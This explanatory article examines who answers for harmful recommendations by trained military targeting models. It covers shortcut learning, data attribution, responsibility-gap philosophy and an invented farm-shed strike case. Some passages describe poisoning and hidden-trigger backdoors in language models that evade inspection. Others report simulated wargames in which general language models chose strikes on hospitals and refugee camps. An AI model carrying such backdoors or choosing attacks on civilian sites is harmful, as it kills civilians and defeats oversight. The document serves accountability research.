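# Who is responsible when a trained military AI model makes a harmful recommendation that nobody instructed

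## What is a harmful decision that nobody instructed?

Armed forces use software to help them decide what to attack. Much of it now runs on trained models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples (training data) rather than following instructions a programmer wrote. Such a model can recommend a harmful act that nobody ordered and that no line of its code calls for. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, gives the example of a model that classes a school as an ammunition depot because its training data were biased, incomplete or out of date. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about who should answer for the deaths that follow: the people who built the model, the military organisation that put it into service, or the officer who acted on its output.

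An uninstructed recommendation is an output that follows from what the model learned and not from a rule or an order. The phrase "nobody instructed" is loose, because somebody did ask for a model that finds, say, missile launchers, though nobody asked for the particular feature it uses to identify them. "Decision" is also loose, since in most of the cases at issue the software recommends and a person decides. If an enemy deliberately tampers with the training data, somebody did intend the error, which is a different problem.

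### Learned patterns, rules and orders

Most of these models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as layers of connected processing nodes in which each connection has a strength, or "weight". The numbers that make up a satellite picture pass through the layers, which produce a score, such as 0.94 for "missile launcher". People label the training pictures with the right answers. During training, when a score is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to more pictures. Early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to whole objects, without anyone writing down what a launcher looks like.

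The procedure favours whatever reduces the error, which may be something other than the launcher. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured it on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This result alone shows only that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, because the network never saw a vehicle in training. But Shaya also cites an earlier test on a network trained on complete images. Removing the ground cut that network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as large a drop as removing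 the vehicle caused.

A shortcut does no harm while the surroundings stay the same. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. A second network, trained on the vehicles without most of their surroundings, scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so relying on the background had lowered the first network's accuracy there. The usual test score would not have revealed this. Two networks that Shaya compared both scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images, although one could extract more information from the background than the other. The mechanism carries over to a targeting system, but the percentages do not, because these networks sort vehicles into types and do not search a landscape for them. Specialists have known about the problem since researchers reported it in MSTAR in 2004 and 2005, which bears on what a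 developer could have expected.

Developers can use counter-examples as a partial remedy. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes networks trained to find missile sites in satellite images, and to find the missiles and launch vehicles within them. Such networks are useful because they are fast. An earlier system that this work built on had cut the search of about 2,100 candidate locations to some 42 minutes, 81 times faster than people looking by eye. The counter-examples were pictures of similar terrain close to each site, and those for the missile detector later included empty launch pads. When a network trains on many empty pads labeled "no missile", treating the pad as the missile does little to improve its accuracy in training.

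A programmed rule works differently from a trained model. Air-defence systems generally use simple rule-based software, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A rule might mark any aircraft as a threat if it flies towards a ship above a certain speed and sends no civilian signal. If the rule marks an airliner as a threat, investigators can find the line of code, read it and ask its author why it doesn't account for that case. With an order, one person tells another what they want done, and the second person understands it and can query or refuse it.

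Nobody writes the patterns that a trained model learns. *Moral Machines on the Battlefield* (Carroll, 2026), an article for the Australian defence site The Forge, points out that the reasoning inside such systems can be opaque even to their designers. Whether anyone can trace a bad output to the training examples behind it is a separate technical question. But people chose the pictures, the labels and the tests, and much of the dispute over responsibility is about how responsible those choices make them.

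### Software that recommends and weapons that attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines how each causes harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output as true and acts on it. Decision-support systems are also used at more stages of targeting. They may help to draw up the target list before an attack, suggest a munition, and estimate the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon operates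 during the attack itself.

The same hardware can be either kind of system, depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. The operator decides whether to engage the target in manual mode, but the system engages on its own in "auto-fire" mode.

Most of what follows concerns decision-support systems, for two reasons. Armies already rely on them heavily, and they leave a person between the system's output and the strike, so there is always a commander who might be held responsible, though it is difficult to say for what. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in March 2026 and that it supported almost all of 13,500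 American strikes in Iran. Whether such tools spare civilians is disputed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm.

### Three parties and their many hands

The developer is whoever builds or trains the model or the software around it. This is often more than one firm, since different developers sometimes carry out different stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A base-model maker trains a general model on a very large dataset. An integrator adapts it to one task with a smaller set of examples and builds it into a product. Labellers mark what each example shows, and they may work for yet another company. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, put labelling out to contract separately, for up to $708 million. The contract was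 partly to support its Maven image models, which the agency says "rely heavily on robust data labeling". Enabled Intelligence won it, according to Breaking Defense (*Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*).

The deployer is the military organisation that buys, tests, configures and fields the system. Its procurement office writes the requirements and signs the contract. Its testers choose the test conditions and decide whether the product is good enough. Another unit configures the system by connecting it to live data, choosing the region it covers and setting the score above which it raises an alert.

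The third party is the commander, the officer with authority to approve or refuse the action the system recommends. An operator also works the system and passes its output up the chain of command, and a legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the proposed strike would be lawful.

When many people contribute to one bad outcome, philosophers call it the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) recounts the standard case in computing, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports all contributed, and any one of these might have been harmless without the rest. The investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to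 blame a single person, but they did not conclude that nobody was to blame.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that "humans – not machines – remain legally responsible" for decisions to use force. Calling a person "responsible" can mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

Moral blame is a response to a person who has done wrong, and causing harm is not always enough to deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but does not obviously deserve blame for it. Philosophers differ on what blame is for. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought that its whole point was to influence future conduct, so the person to blame is the one whose motives a sanction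 can usefully change. P. F. Strawson, in 1962, saw it as part of how people respond to the goodwill or disregard that others show them. On Schlick's view, there is a case for blaming whichever party can best prevent the next accident involving military software. Critics reply that such views could justify blaming people known to be innocent.

Criminal guilt is a court's finding that a particular person committed an offence, and it exposes that person to punishment. It normally requires a guilty mind, meaning the intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the offence specifies. The main offences in war are war crimes, which cover only certain serious violations of the law of armed conflict, so many wrongful or careless acts are not war crimes.

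A duty to compensate concerns who should pay for the victims' losses. In civil law this duty often depends on carelessness, but in some fields it applies without fault, so a company may have to pay for damage even if it did nothing blameworthy to cause it.

The country whose forces did the harm bears state responsibility for it. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state's conduct includes that of its organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The state must then make full reparation, which can include compensation. It may owe this reparation to another state or to the international community as a whole, but the articles do not settle what individual victims can claim.

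*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes the rules on criminal and state responsibility as complementary, with the first holding individuals responsible and the second providing collective responsibility. A state can therefore owe reparation for a strike in which no soldier committed a crime, and convicting a soldier does not release the state from its duty to make reparation.

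### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces two conditions for blame to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the act originate in the person and be up to them, so someone acting under compulsion does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that the person be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. This condition is harder to meet here, because nobody is aware of a pattern the model has learned until it causes trouble.

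The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if a warning sign was above the button, or if he had thrown away the booklet that explained it, because most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant.

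Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some say he must have foreseen a broken arm, or an event of exactly that kind. Others say it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt, and many writers ask only whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The choice matters for trained models because hardly anyone could predict which building a model will mistake for a launcher, while anyone who knows the research on shortcuts can foresee the general risk that it will mistake some building.

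Philosophers also disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act that they knew was wrong at the time. John would have to have known that he ought to read the booklet when he threw it away. Their opponents think this view excuses too many people, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Zimmerman's view would excuse a developer who skipped a test without thinking about it, but his opponents may well hold that developer blameworthy.

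With trained models, control and knowledge tend to belong to different people. The commander controls the strike but knows little about the training data, and the developer who knows that data has no say over the strike. Some philosophers conclude that this leaves a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

### The farm shed: an invented case

The case below, including its numbers, is invented. It resembles one Carroll sketches, in which an operator who is short of time trusts a high confidence score.

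An integrator adapts a general image model to find mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures, using 2,000 training pictures. Half of them show a launcher. In 980 of those 1,000, the launcher stands beside an earth bank, because nearly all the pictures come from permanent bases, where crews pile up earth to protect against blasts. Of the 1,000 pictures without a launcher, 10 contain a bank. A model that responded only to banks would be right on 1,970 of the 2,000 pictures (980 + 990), or 98.5%. Banks are also larger than launchers and harder to hide, so the model learns to detect banks instead.

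The army later moves the system to a farming district, where people build earth banks against floods. On the third day, it flags a long shed beside one of these banks with a score of 0.94. The commander approves a strike. Farm workers are eating inside, and the strike kills twelve civilians. Engineers afterwards edit the bank out of the image and run the model again, and the score drops to 0.08. Nobody in the chain wanted to hit a farm, and the software contains no rule about sheds or banks.

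| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model maker | Trained a general image model and licensed it to the integrator | That such models can rely on backgrounds, and that the licence allowed military use |
| Labeller | Drew a box around each launcher, as the contract required | That banks appeared in nearly all the launcher pictures; nobody had asked for a note of it |
| Integrator | Chose the pictures, trained the model, and measured 98.5% accuracy on further pictures from the same bases | Where the pictures came from, and the published research on shortcuts; it never tried the model on banks without launchers |
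| Procurement office | Bought the system on the strength of the 98.5% | That the army might use it anywhere; it did not ask where the pictures came from |
| Testers | Passed the system after trials on a range where the launchers also stood beside banks | That the trials included no farmland, which they wrote in an annex to their report |
| Configuring unit | Moved the system to the farming district and set alerts to appear above 0.90 | That the district was farmland; it had the test report and had not read the annex |
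| Operator | Studied the picture for two minutes and passed on the alert | That a long roof was visible and a launcher was not, and that earlier alerts, near enemy bases, had nearly all been right |
| Legal adviser | Advised that a missile launcher is a lawful target | That the identification rested on the software alone |
| Commander | Approved the strike without waiting 40 minutes for a drone to look at the site | That a drone was free and that a real launcher might fire first; nothing about the model's trouble with backgrounds |

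## Can a harmful recommendation be traced to its training data?

When the engineers in the farm-shed case edited the earth bank out of the picture, the score fell sharply. That test showed them what the model responded to, but not which training pictures caused the response or who chose those pictures. To find out, an investigator has to work back from the output to the training set. This is often feasible for a small image model with complete records, at least for a whole group of pictures. For a large language model, current methods give only a rough ranking of the examples that influenced the output, and the rankings differ between methods.

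### Six routes from data to harm

Wrong labels are the simplest way for training data to cause a harmful recommendation. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then continued its training on a set that included 500 doctored images. Each showed a digit from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and was wrongly labelled "7". Afterwards the network read almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7. When the training set also included plenty of correctly labelled digits, the network made this mistake on at most 0.3% of digits without the patch, so a test set without patched digits would hardly have revealed the error.

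A sample can have correct labels and still be unrepresentative. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one language model on a collection of freely licensed text and a similar one on Wikipedia, then tested both on 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The two names in a fact appeared together at least ten times for only 601 of the facts in the first collection, compared with 3,221 in Wikipedia. The first model got 3.6% of the facts right and the second 13.4%. The test ranks a fixed list of candidate answers, so it always produces a top answer, even on a subject that the training text barely covers. Similarly, an image model trained on very few farms still gives every farm building a score.

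Ordinary testing may not reveal that a model will make harmful recommendations. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that good test results are evidence of how a system will perform only if both the training and test examples represent the conditions in which it will be used. They think this assumption is as hard to justify as any other inference from past cases to future ones.

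The earth bank is a misleading cue, like the ground around the vehicles in Shaya's radar images. A simple statistical model from Clarke and colleagues helps explain why training settles on such cues. When two features always occur together, the examples don't show which one goes with the label. Training then tends to favour the more prominent feature, because using it to fit the data takes a smaller change to the weights. Banks are more prominent than launchers. More pictures of banks without launchers would have separated the two, but the integrator's training set had only ten.

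Conditions can also change after training. Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy on new kinds of scene, and in the farm-shed case the army itself changed the scenes when it moved the system to farmland. (Giving a sound model out-of-date intelligence to read, as reportedly happened at Minab in the 2026 Iran war, is a different fault.)

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open language model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 much broader questions, and a second model classified about 45% of the answers as harmful. Such answers were very rare before the fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) studies the same effect with training sets of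 insecure computer code and bad medical advice. None of these experiments involved targeting, but an integrator that adapts a general language model to one military task and tests it only on that task could miss such a change.

The last route is deliberate poisoning, in which somebody plants training examples that make the model misbehave, usually only when a chosen cue is present. Clarke and colleagues found that planted examples can have no effect alone but take effect when mixed with ordinary ones. They used a harmless hidden behaviour, answering in German. A language model fine-tuned on 5,000 planted examples alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present and never when it was absent. An inspector who tested only the planted examples would therefore have missed the poisoning.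 Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights, however much clean text the models also trained on.

### What general language models do in a simulated war

A general language model's behaviour is hard to trace to any one of these routes because its training set is vast and mixes many kinds of text, but researchers can still measure the behaviour. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, whose makers all had American defence contracts or products in defence use.

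Each simulation had six unnamed nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The crisis was always the same aerial confrontation, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian sites: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Choosing any of these conflicts with the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. Five more were strikes on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, which are lawful targets in some circumstances.

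| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian site | Civilian-site strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

These choices count as uninstructed here because the list offered strikes on hospitals but nobody told the models to choose them. The region made no reliable difference to the civilian strikes, but the expected harm grew as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian and dual-use strike a casualty score based on three historical examples, and the average score of the strikes chosen rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

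These results are weak evidence of how often a real system would recommend an unlawful strike. Half of the 30 options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and a model could make up to 252 choices in a single run. There were no human players, so nobody knows whether officers given the same list would have done better. With 30 runs per model, the estimates are imprecise, and only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes is statistically reliable. All three models were general versions, not adapted for military use, and are now more than a year old. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the tendencies would survive adaptation, because learned associations are hard to remove, but did not test this.

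Comparing models is more useful than looking at their absolute rates. A deployer that runs the same scenarios on three products before buying one gets some warning of how they differ. But it doesn't learn which training data produced the difference, because the benchmark measures only what the models do.

### Training again without one example

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Verbatim attribution searches the training text for passages that the output repeats. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much an example influenced the output, even if the output copies nothing from it. A target recommendation rarely copies training text, so gradient-based attribution matters more here.

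The most direct way to measure a training picture's influence is by experiment. The investigator first records the trained model's loss on the case in question, a number that grows as the output moves away from a chosen answer. In the farm-shed case, the natural choice of answer for the picture of the shed is "launcher", because that is the output to explain. The investigator then removes one training picture, trains the model again from the same starting point, and records the new loss. If the loss has gone up, the removed picture had been pushing the model towards "launcher".

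Measuring the effect of one training example requires keeping everything else about the training run the same. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) therefore defines the exact test as a replay of the original run, with one example left out of the step in which it appeared. The example's influence is the final loss without it minus the final loss with it. Testing all of the integrator's 2,000 pictures this way takes 2,000 further training runs, which is feasible for a small image model but impractical for a large language model with billions of documents.

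### The influence function

Influence functions avoid the retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to calculate what would happen if one training example counted very slightly more:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the weights of the trained model.
- z is the training example, and z_test is the case to explain (the shed, with the answer "launcher").
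- L is the loss.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss at the training example. It is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss on that example would rise if the weight increased.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one example into the shift in the weights that would result.
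- ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ is the gradient at the test case, laid out as a row (the ᵀ) so that the multiplication gives a single number.

The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. If an invented model has only one weight, its gradient is −2 at the test case and −1 at the training picture, and H is 4, then the influence is −(−2) × ¼ × (−1) = −0.5. The negative result means that giving the picture more weight would lower the loss on "launcher", so the picture supports the wrong output. Removing it from a set of 2,000 cuts its share by 1/2,000, so the loss would rise by about 0.5/2,000, or 0.00025. Sindlinger and colleagues note that some researchers report the effect of removal instead, which flips the sign. Anyone reading an expert's report needs to know which version it uses.

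The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but engineers usually stop before that. The Hessian is also far too big to use directly, since for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. Practical methods replace it with a smaller approximation. A common one, EK-FAC, works layer by layer from much smaller tables.

### Accuracy and cost on large models

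Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, tested several methods of estimating how much each training passage influences a model by comparing them with actual retraining. They trained three language models on 512 short passages, removed 50 of the passages one at a time, and checked whether each method ranked those 50 in the right order of influence. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. EK-FAC in its full form scored 0.66 on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 0.40 on a model with 7 billion weights, where it took 57 minutes on one data-centre chip. The best method that the chip could run at that size, which follows the recorded course of training and uses a sample of the weights, scored 0.63 in under three minutes. The version that uses all the weights scored 0.85 on GPT-2 but ran out of memory on the larger models.

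Accuracy also depends on how the developer trained the model. Deng and colleagues got correlations between 0.28 and 0.67 on one model with about a billion weights by changing only the size of the training steps. Older methods that assume a different training procedure from the one in common use did worse, at 0.16 to 0.33.

Liu and colleagues also ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four chips, and measured its speed and memory use but not its accuracy. It processed 5.6 passages of 512 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, the four chips would take about eleven years to process a training set of a trillion tokens. *Influcoder* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive at the scale of modern training sets. An integrator's fine-tuning set is much smaller, so an investigator could feasibly search it even when the base-model maker's data are unavailable.

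The top-ranked examples also may not be the relevant ones. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model, and kept the cases where it no longer got the answer right. They then checked the ten sentences that each method ranked highest for the original model. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern, but for facts, at most 35% contained the fact. Many of the others were related to the answer but didn't state it, such as sentences that mentioned Paris but not France. The models were small, and results on larger ones may differ.

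Attribution is harder when many training examples repeat the same content, and the earth bank appears in 980 pictures. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method EK-FAC recovered 70% of the true sources. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered 45%, and another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points on their test, so part of the problem may be fixable.

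An expert witness would also have to defend the choice of attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that use the same kind of information agreed moderately, but those that use different kinds, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little. According to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the result depends on how the investigator specifies the behaviour to explain, even when the model and data are fixed. Two honest experts could therefore give a court different lists of training examples, and each side could call the expert whose list helped its case.

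### Investigating the farm shed

The farm-shed model is a fairly easy case, because it is small and its fine-tuning set has only 2,000 pictures. Even so, ranking the pictures one by one would be a poor way to start, because removing any one of the 980 launcher pictures with banks would leave 979 others and barely change the score. Removing all 980 would leave only 20 launcher pictures, which is probably too few for the model to learn from.

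A better experiment is to add several hundred pictures of banks without launchers, retrain the model a few times to allow for chance, and run it on the shed picture again. If the score drops sharply each time, the lopsided sample explains the error. Ranking the existing pictures could not reveal this, because attribution methods score only the examples in the training set, and the problem here is the pictures that nobody collected.

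How far the investigator gets depends on which records survive.

| Record | What an investigator could establish with it | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model in service | That the bank drove the score | Whether tests on a similar model apply to this one |
| Training pictures and labels | That 980 of 1,000 launcher pictures contain a bank, and that the labels are right | Whether the cause was a lopsided sample, wrong labels or planted pictures |
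| Training log (order of examples, settings, software versions) | What a replay with different pictures would have produced | Whether a change after retraining comes from the pictures or from the settings |
| Provenance records | Who collected, selected and labelled the pictures, and on what instructions | Which firm or unit made each choice |
| Operating log | The picture, score, alert threshold and model version on the day | Whether the model really gave 0.94, and whether someone had changed the threshold |

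An investigator who has only the model's weights can still use the engineers' editing test, but several explanations of the error remain possible. If the investigator has the training data but not the weights, they can show that the sample was lopsided and train a similar model, though the integrator could object that the model in service was different.

Investigators will often lack the base-model maker's data, because the set is huge and the maker may not hand it over. They can partly get around this by adapting a fresh copy of the same base model on a balanced set of pictures. If the error doesn't come back, the integrator's pictures are the likely cause.

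Provenance records are the hardest to reconstruct later, because the picture files may not show who rejected the farmland pictures or why. Technical records are easier to keep if someone plans for them. The software that Liu and colleagues describe can save each example's gradients during an ordinary training run, indexed by a digital fingerprint of the example and the step at which it entered training. An investigator could use the saved gradients years later without repeating the run. A later section covers whether the law requires anyone to keep such records.

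### From the data to a person

Suppose the investigator proves beyond doubt that the 980 pictures caused the error. Each is a genuine, correctly labelled picture of a real launcher, and the people who took and labelled them did nothing wrong. An influence score measures how much an example contributed to an output, not whether anyone was at fault. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame", but an accurate one could too, if a court treated the source of the data as the culprit.

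An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues found that the same examples created a hidden behaviour in one training set but had no effect in another. If two suppliers each deliver a batch that is harmless alone, neither could have found the problem by testing its own batch, but the integrator that combined them could have tested the mixture. The effect also varies between models. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential pieces of bad advice differed from one model to another, so a supplier could sell identical data to two firms and be ranked as the most influential source for only one of them. The cause may also be too widespread to attribute to a few examples. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential 20% of examples, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 45% to about 40%.

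Blame also depends on what people knew and what they could have done, and the evidence for that is in contracts, test plans and messages, not in the model's weights. In this case, those records would show that the integrator never tested the model on banks without launchers, and that the configuring unit didn't read the testers' annex. Retraining can support a case against the integrator by showing that a cheap test would have exposed the error. No attribution method can settle whether the integrator should have run that test, because that depends on the standard of care.

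Awarding compensation may require less tracing than assigning blame does. Marino and Tamburrini point out that the law has long dealt with damage whose causes nobody can fully identify. Parents can be liable for damage done by their children, and producers for damage done by their goods, partly because producers expect to profit from those goods. Under that approach, a court could order the integrator to pay for the twelve deaths without knowing which pictures caused them.

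## Does unpredictability leave nobody to blame?

Nobody at the integrator could have predicted that the model would mistake that particular shed for a launcher. Some philosophers think this kind of unpredictability removes the basis for blame. They argue that if the people who build and use a machine can't tell what it will do, they don't control it, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they don't control. The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use or choose their own targets. It is much weaker for a model that recommends a target to an officer, because the developer can measure how often the model is wrong and the officer can reject the recommendation.

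### Matthias's argument from control

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, applied it to learning machines. Matthias begins with ordinary products. A manual tells the user what the product will do, which gives the user control over it and therefore responsibility for it. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user expects that. Learning machines upset this division, in four steps:

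1. The people who make and use a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
2. Because they cannot predict it, they do not have enough control over it.
3. A person is responsible only for what they control.
4. So when the machine causes harm, none of these people is responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since delivery.

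Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct a mistake, but the developer of a neural network can only infer what it has learned by testing it. If the network keeps learning after deployment, old test results no longer describe it, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

The launcher model in the farm-shed case is opaque in this way, but it stopped learning before the army received it, so testers could have run the same model on thousands of pictures of farmland. A model that the developer retrains every week on fresh data would be closer to Matthias's lift.

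Another of Matthias's examples counts against the argument. A program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no pathologist. Its makers tuned it to rarely miss a cancer, so it raises more false alarms. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were known beforehand. That may be right, but a lack of foresight isn't the reason, since the makers chose which kind of mistake would be more common. Matthias also rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because the program exists for places without experts. The farm-shed commander did have a way to check, since a drone was available.

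### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the ethics of war and gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the aircraft does it.

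The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

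The commander looks like a better candidate. When an artillery shell lands off target, armies hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible, because that officer accepted the risk. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning may apply to an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" means only that nobody can reliably predict what it will do. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but don't determine its actions, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the commander responsible for its choices.

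That leaves the machine, but holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, such weapons will resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to blame. Sparrow also holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each death, partly because the relatives are owed an explanation, and therefore concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

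Sparrow's concession about artillery matters most for the models that armies use now. The launcher model has no aims of its own, and its errors are in one way easier to anticipate than a shell's. Shells scatter at random, but the model will tend to misclassify any long shed beside an earth bank, so a tester who tries a few such sheds will find the fault. Sparrow's own reasoning therefore implies that unpredictability alone does not excuse the officer.

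Sparrow also accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for the time being. But a fighter pilot may rely on a display that uses software to interpret radar data and mark other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft if the display is wrong. The pilot controls the shot, so Matthias's argument from control doesn't apply. The pilot's possible excuse is ignorance, as the farm-shed commander's would be.

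### Foreseeing errors of a kind

Whether ignorance excuses people depends partly on what they could have known. Matthias considers statistical knowledge only in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. But an invented example, separate from the farm shed, suggests that such figures can help a great deal.

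A model finds 90% of the launchers it is shown and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. The developer tests it on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other objects. It flags 900 launchers and 20 other objects, so 900 of its 920 flags are right, or 98%. The army then uses it in a region with 100 launchers among 10,000 objects. It flags 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, so only 90 of its 288 flags are right, or 31%.

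The model is exactly as good as it was in the test. The share of right flags has fallen because launchers are rarer. In general:

share of flags that are right = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the share of launchers that the model finds (0.9), f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags (0.02), and p is the share of all objects that are launchers. For the region, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%.

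| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (as in the test) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Once fewer than about one object in 46 is a launcher, most of the flags are wrong.

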